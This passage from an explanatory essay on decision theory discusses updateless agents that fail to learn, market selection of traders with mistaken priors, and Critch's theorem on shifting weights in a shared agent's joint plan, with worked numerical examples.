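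Demski proposes a condition called *eventual learning*. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₙ its beliefs if it updated on its first n observations. At time t, the agent follows the plan that is best according to Pₙ with n = f(t), where f(t) may lag behind t but must grow without limit. The agent therefore ignores recent observations for a while but eventually uses each one. In the weekly example, it might pay for a year and then stop, which would lose it $5,200 after tails and gain it $520,000 after heads.

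With a new toss every week, the agent can keep paying. If f(t) is half of t, then in round 100 it estimates the probability of heads from the first 50 tosses and ignores the current toss. It keeps paying if about half of those 50 came up heads, and stops if 15 did.

Eventual learning does not help an agent that is certain of 0.5, because no number of tosses changes its forecast. Some earlier proposals for "open-minded" updateless agents might help. One of the people who made them explains in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that agents were to revise their priors when they became aware of new possibilities or thought further about how to choose a prior. An agent that had never considered a probability of 0.3 could then add it to its list. But someone still has to specify when a possibility counts as new and how much weight to give it.

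Demski also defines a stricter condition, *learning-UDT*, which requires the agent's decisions to eventually agree with every Pₙ, including the original prior P₀. An agent could meet this condition only if its prior did not make it sacrifice wealth forever for possibilities it had ruled out. Demski leaves open whether such a prior can still be rich enough for the agent to learn about predictors.

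The main objection to eventual learning is that the agent expects, by its own prior, to do better if it never drops the old plan, so it has a reason to modify itself to keep that plan. Demski replies that nobody has proved that an ordinary updateless agent would keep its own decision rule either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later sketched some basic results on when several versions of updateless agents would keep their decision rules.

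A commenter also objected that an agent cannot know in advance which updates are safe, since someone might punish it for any of them. Demski answers that the agent can accept some offers and refuse others, and so get part of the reward without giving up too much if the coin has landed tails. In Demski's example, an agent with $500 expects five requests for $100, all based on a single toss. Each request it would accept earns it $10,000 if the toss lands heads. To be fair to both cases, the agent maximises the product of its final wealth after heads and after tails.

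| Requests accepted | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent accepts two requests. Demski justifies maximising the product by imagining that the two cases bargain with each other. But when heads and tails are equally likely, maximising the product is the same as maximising the average logarithm of wealth, so an ordinary updateless agent with logarithmic utility would also accept exactly two. The agent's caution limits its losses in this example but does not make it learn.

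These proposals are unfinished. LessWrong's page on the subject, which Demski edited in May 2026, still describes updateless decision theory as a theory that "in some senses, does not learn".

### From markets to artificial agents

Learning algorithms already do much of the trading on stock exchanges and the bidding for online advertisements. Easley and colleagues present their results as guidance for choosing such algorithms. The results are most relevant to a program that reinvests its own capital in a liquid market. For other artificial agents, it is less clear that a wrong prior leads to ruin.

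The theorems describe wealth in the history that occurs, which may not be what the agent values. An updateless agent that paid after a hundred tails still considers its plan the best according to its prior, because that plan would have made it rich in other histories. Its poverty is a problem for an owner who wanted money in the actual history. It also limits the agent's ability to pursue any goal that requires money.

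Developers may also select agents by criteria other than wealth. Soto asks whether AI training favours updateless agents and finds the answer unclear. It would depend partly on which results developers count. Agents that pay will score better on average if developers train them on many complete rounds of the predictor's game with a fair coin, but agents that refuse will score better if developers include only the rounds in which the predictor asks for money.

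Market selection also requires losses to compound. Suppose an agent in the repeated game has a fixed budget and stakes $100 every round, while its owner collects the winnings and covers the losses. If the probability of heads is 0.42, this agent makes an average profit of $5 per round. If an agent instead stakes a sixth of its wealth at the same odds, its wealth shrinks by about 1.2 per cent per round. Even at a probability of 0.3, the agent with the fixed budget loses only $25 per round on average, and it can continue for as long as its owner is willing to pay.

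For competitors to ruin the agent, someone must also be able to bet against its error. An agent that writes software for a fixed fee can hold a wrong belief about economic growth indefinitely, because its work gives rivals no way to profit from the belief. In the repeated game where the probability of heads is 0.3, the agent that is certain it is 0.5 loses about 0.061 in log wealth per round to the predictor. If it also bet on similar tosses against a rival who knew the true probability, it would fall behind that rival by a further 0.082 per round.

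Finally, Easley and colleagues assume that no trader considers their own effect on prices, and that nobody designs a strategy to exploit a rival's fixed algorithm. An opponent who can predict an agent's plan may break the second assumption. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that prediction takes computing power and that agents can make it harder, for example by randomizing some decisions. A trading program with secret code is therefore close to the ordinary case, in which updatelessness makes no difference. An agent that shows its code to the agents it deals with is much easier to predict, and what it plans to do in situations that never arise can still affect its wealth.

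## Joint plans between agents with different priors

One of Soto's worries about updateless agents was that agents with different priors may fail to coordinate. They could avoid this by agreeing at the start on a single plan that serves them all, for example by building a machine to act for them jointly. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that if no other plan would suit every party better, the machine must increasingly favour the party whose prior best predicts what it observes. Critch wanted to make sharing a powerful AI system more attractive to rival nations than racing to build separate ones.

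### Dividing a cake

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

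John Harsanyi showed that when everyone has the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal plan maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Fixed weights cannot produce the bet on the cake. If Alice's weight is below one third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. If it is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake, and if it is above two thirds, Alice always gets the whole cake. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two of these choices, but even then either Alice or Bob expects at most 20.

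### The theorem and its proof

The theorem for two parties has these premises:

- The parties agree on what the agent can do, what it can observe and how many steps it will take.
- Each party has its own probabilities for what will happen and its own utility function over complete histories of the world.
- The agent remembers everything, and can choose at random between plans at the start.
- The parties know the plan and each other's beliefs, and still disagree.
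- No other plan is better for both parties, when each judges by its own beliefs.

Critch proves that there are then starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, after every history h, the agent chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(h) × E₁ + w₂ × P₂(h) × E₂.

Here P₁(h) is the probability party 1 initially assigned to the agent's observations so far, taking the agent's actions as given. E₁ is the utility party 1 now expects from the action under its updated beliefs. In effect, each observation multiplies a party's weight by the probability the party assigned to it.

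The proof begins with the pair of expected utilities that each plan gives the two parties. These pairs form a convex set because the agent can randomise between plans. Therefore, if no other plan is better for both parties, a plan maximises w₁ × (party 1's expected utility) + w₂ × (party 2's expected utility) for some pair of weights w₁ and w₂.

A single Bayesian would maximise the same sum if they believed that someone had secretly tossed a biased coin. With probability w₁ it landed on party 1's side, in which case the world works as party 1 believes and only party 1's utility counts. Otherwise, the same holds for party 2. The Bayesian never sees the coin but can learn from observations how it landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it landed on party 1's side, given history h, is proportional to w₁ × P₁(h), and working backwards from the last step gives the formula. If the parties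 have the same beliefs, P₁(h) always equals P₂(h), so the weights never change and Harsanyi's result follows.

The imaginary coin links how the world works to whose wishes ought to count. Critch suggests that a person who acted on such a mixture of outlooks might experience the shift as discovering the answer to a moral question.

### The same weights as in the market

Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one puts the probability of "yes" at 0.7 and the other at 0.6. After a first "yes", their weights are about 0.54 and 0.46. After 70 "yes" outcomes in 100 periods, they are about 0.90 and 0.10. These are also the shares of wealth that traders with the same beliefs would hold in a market with logarithmic utility.

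The numbers match because both results follow from Pareto optimality when the parties hold different beliefs. In the complete markets of Blume and Easley, an efficient allocation also maximises a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities, each calculated with that trader's own beliefs. If the shared agent only had to divide a fixed output every period, and both parties had logarithmic utility and the same discount factor, it would give them 90 and 10 per cent of the output after those 100 periods, the same amounts they would have bought in a market. Under the joint plan, the agent settles the bet by changing how much weight it gives each party, so neither pays the other.

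Critch's theorem makes weaker assumptions about preferences than the market theorem, but it establishes less. It describes only how much weight the joint plan gives to each party's preferences, and a party with almost no weight can still do well if it wants the same things as the other party.

When the agent has only a few options, a gradual change in the weights can have a sudden effect. Suppose that each period it can work either on a project that benefits only one party or on a joint project that gives each party 80 per cent of what its own project would. It will choose the joint project until one party's weight passes 0.8, which typically happens after about 64 periods if the true probability is 0.7. The party that believes the probability is 0.6 notices no loss until then, when the agent starts working only for its rival.

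### Betting influence

Abram Demski applies the theorem to agents that choose a joint policy for themselves instead of building a servant. Demski assumes they are *superrational*, meaning they solve every bargaining problem and settle on a Pareto-optimal policy. Their weights then change as if they were betting influence by Kelly's rule. The 0.7 party bets 70 per cent of its weight on "yes" and 30 per cent on "no", as the 0.7 trader does with money.

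Demski found this puzzling. Kelly's rule suits someone whose utility is the logarithm of what they stake, but a party's utility is rarely logarithmic in its weight. In the joint project example, a change in weight from 0.5 to 0.7 makes no immediate difference to a party, while crossing 0.8 makes a large one. A party betting for itself would take such thresholds into account, but the formula leaves them out. Demski therefore concluded that the parties bet this way for the good of the group.

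A commenter replied that self-interest is enough, and tested this on the cake example by varying the value of half a cake. After a red cake, Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1, so the robot gives her the whole cake as long as half is worth less than 27 to each of them. The threshold is the same for two selfish owners deciding before they see the cake: they prefer to bet if half is worth less than 27, and to split the cake if it is worth more. Demski agreed that if a bet is a Pareto improvement, every party would consent to it for selfish reasons, or at least not object.

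This reply explains why the parties would accept a bet that improves on their current plan, but it does not show that each party prefers the whole plan to no agreement. Critch points out that a plan that serves only one party is also Pareto optimal.

Demski also warned that a party's influence, or weight, is more like an exchange rate between the parties' wishes than like money. The agent does not use it up by acting on someone's behalf. The theorem therefore does not imply that altruists should follow Kelly's rule with their money. The commenter made the related point that the weight a losing party keeps reflects how badly it was willing to be treated in a case it thought unlikely, and is not compensation for losing.

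The stakes must also be exactly the Kelly stakes. If both parties staked half as much, the odds in the first round would be the same, but a "yes" would move their weights to about 0.52 and 0.48 instead of 0.54 and 0.46. Later decisions would then use the wrong weights and no longer be Pareto optimal.

### What a wrong prior costs

One party believes the probability is 0.6, and the other believes it is 0.7. Before the agent starts, each expects exactly the same average for its own weight after 100 periods, about 0.79, so both gladly sign. If the true probability is 0.7, the first party's weight will average about 0.21.

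As in the market, a broader prior that included 0.7 would protect the party. The parties could instead agree to limit or prohibit the shift. The table compares three rules for dividing the output of period 100 between two parties with logarithmic utility and equal starting weights. Each figure is the guaranteed share of output that a party would find as good as the rule.

| Rule | Value to each party by its own prior | Value to the 0.6 party if the truth is 0.7 |
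|---|---|---|
| Weights shift freely | about 72% | about 8% |
| Weights shift, but nobody gets less than a quarter | about 65% | about 30% |
| Equal shares whatever happens | 50% | 50% |

Equal shares would protect the 0.6 party best, but by its own prior they are the worst of the three options.

### Refusing to bet

The parties could also refuse on principle to let a disagreement about facts decide whom the agent serves. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a standard they could adopt, which rejects trades that people want only because their beliefs are incompatible.

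Under this standard, betting on the cake is no improvement over splitting it. Alice gains from the bet only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third, so they would never both want the bet if they shared the same belief. If they refuse it, each gets 20 instead of the 27 they expected from it.

In return, they avoid waste. Suppose the true probability of red is 0.9, so the bet gives Alice 27 on average and Bob 3. If the robot instead ignored the colour, splitting the cake with probability 0.3 and otherwise giving it all to Alice, Alice would still get 27 on average but Bob would get 6. Blume and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises in markets.

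The standard still allows people who disagree to work together. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, an inventor thinks her company has a 90 per cent chance of earning $10 million, but will not risk $1 million of her own. An investor puts the chance at 30 per cent, but will supply the money in return for half of the profit. Both would still want this deal if they agreed on 90 per cent, so it meets the standard. A shared agent could follow the same principle, accepting plans that spread risk and rejecting those that are only bets.

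*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces several proofs that no rule for combining preferences under uncertainty can satisfy every reasonable requirement to such spurious unanimity. People who differ in both tastes and beliefs can still agree on a choice because the two differences cancel out.

### When the losing party wants to renegotiate

A plan that both parties welcomed at the start may fail once one of them has lost its influence. Critch and Russell note that such agreements help only if the parties are willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. An updateless party would uphold the plan because it was best according to that party's prior. Other parties may need an enforceable contract.

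*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) examines how a losing party's expectations change. In its simulation, an agent moves across a grid, and each party wants it to reach a different goal. One party believes that every move works as intended, while the other believes that a fifth of moves slip in an unintended direction.

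In a world without slips, the agent first headed for the goal of the party that expected slips. After eight successful moves, the relative weight of the party that considered slips impossible had grown by a factor of 1/0.8⁸, or about 6, and the agent changed direction. The party that expected slips had thought until then that it had a good chance of success, but its estimate of its future reward fell sharply. In a world with slips, the first move failed, so the party that considered slips impossible immediately lost all its weight and knew that the agent would never reach its goal.

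Desai and colleagues recognise that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. The simulation shows how the formula behaves on one small grid, but not whether real partners would leave.

The possibility of renegotiation makes a plan less valuable to both parties even if they never renegotiate. If both expect the loser to insist on equal shares, the plan is worth only 50 per cent to each of them from the start, instead of 72. If each could leave and secure a quarter of the output alone, the best plan they could sustain is the one in the table with a minimum share of a quarter. That minimum lowers the plan's value to each party, judged by its own prior, by about 7 percentage points, although neither expects to need the protection.

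### Choosing weights and reporting beliefs

The parties have to bargain over the starting weights, which the theorem does not determine. Critch notes that each has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without an agreement. They may also reject Pareto optimality itself. In the published NIPS reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), one referee objected that people often prefer a fair plan to a Pareto-optimal one that favours someone else.

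It is also a strong assumption that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice learns that Bob has seen evidence she lacks, she should treat his opinion as evidence before betting against it. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for what Bob has seen, but leaves open how to arrange such a trade.

Parties may also misreport their beliefs. Another referee thought the shifting weights would prevent this, because a party gains influence by supplying a model that fits reality. The weights do discourage wild claims, but a party can still expect to gain by misreporting slightly. Suppose the agent divides its output after a single observation, both parties have logarithmic utility and equal starting weights, and the 0.6 party reports truthfully. By its own prior, the 0.7 party does best to report about 0.67, though the gain is worth less than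 0.1 per cent of the output. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems.
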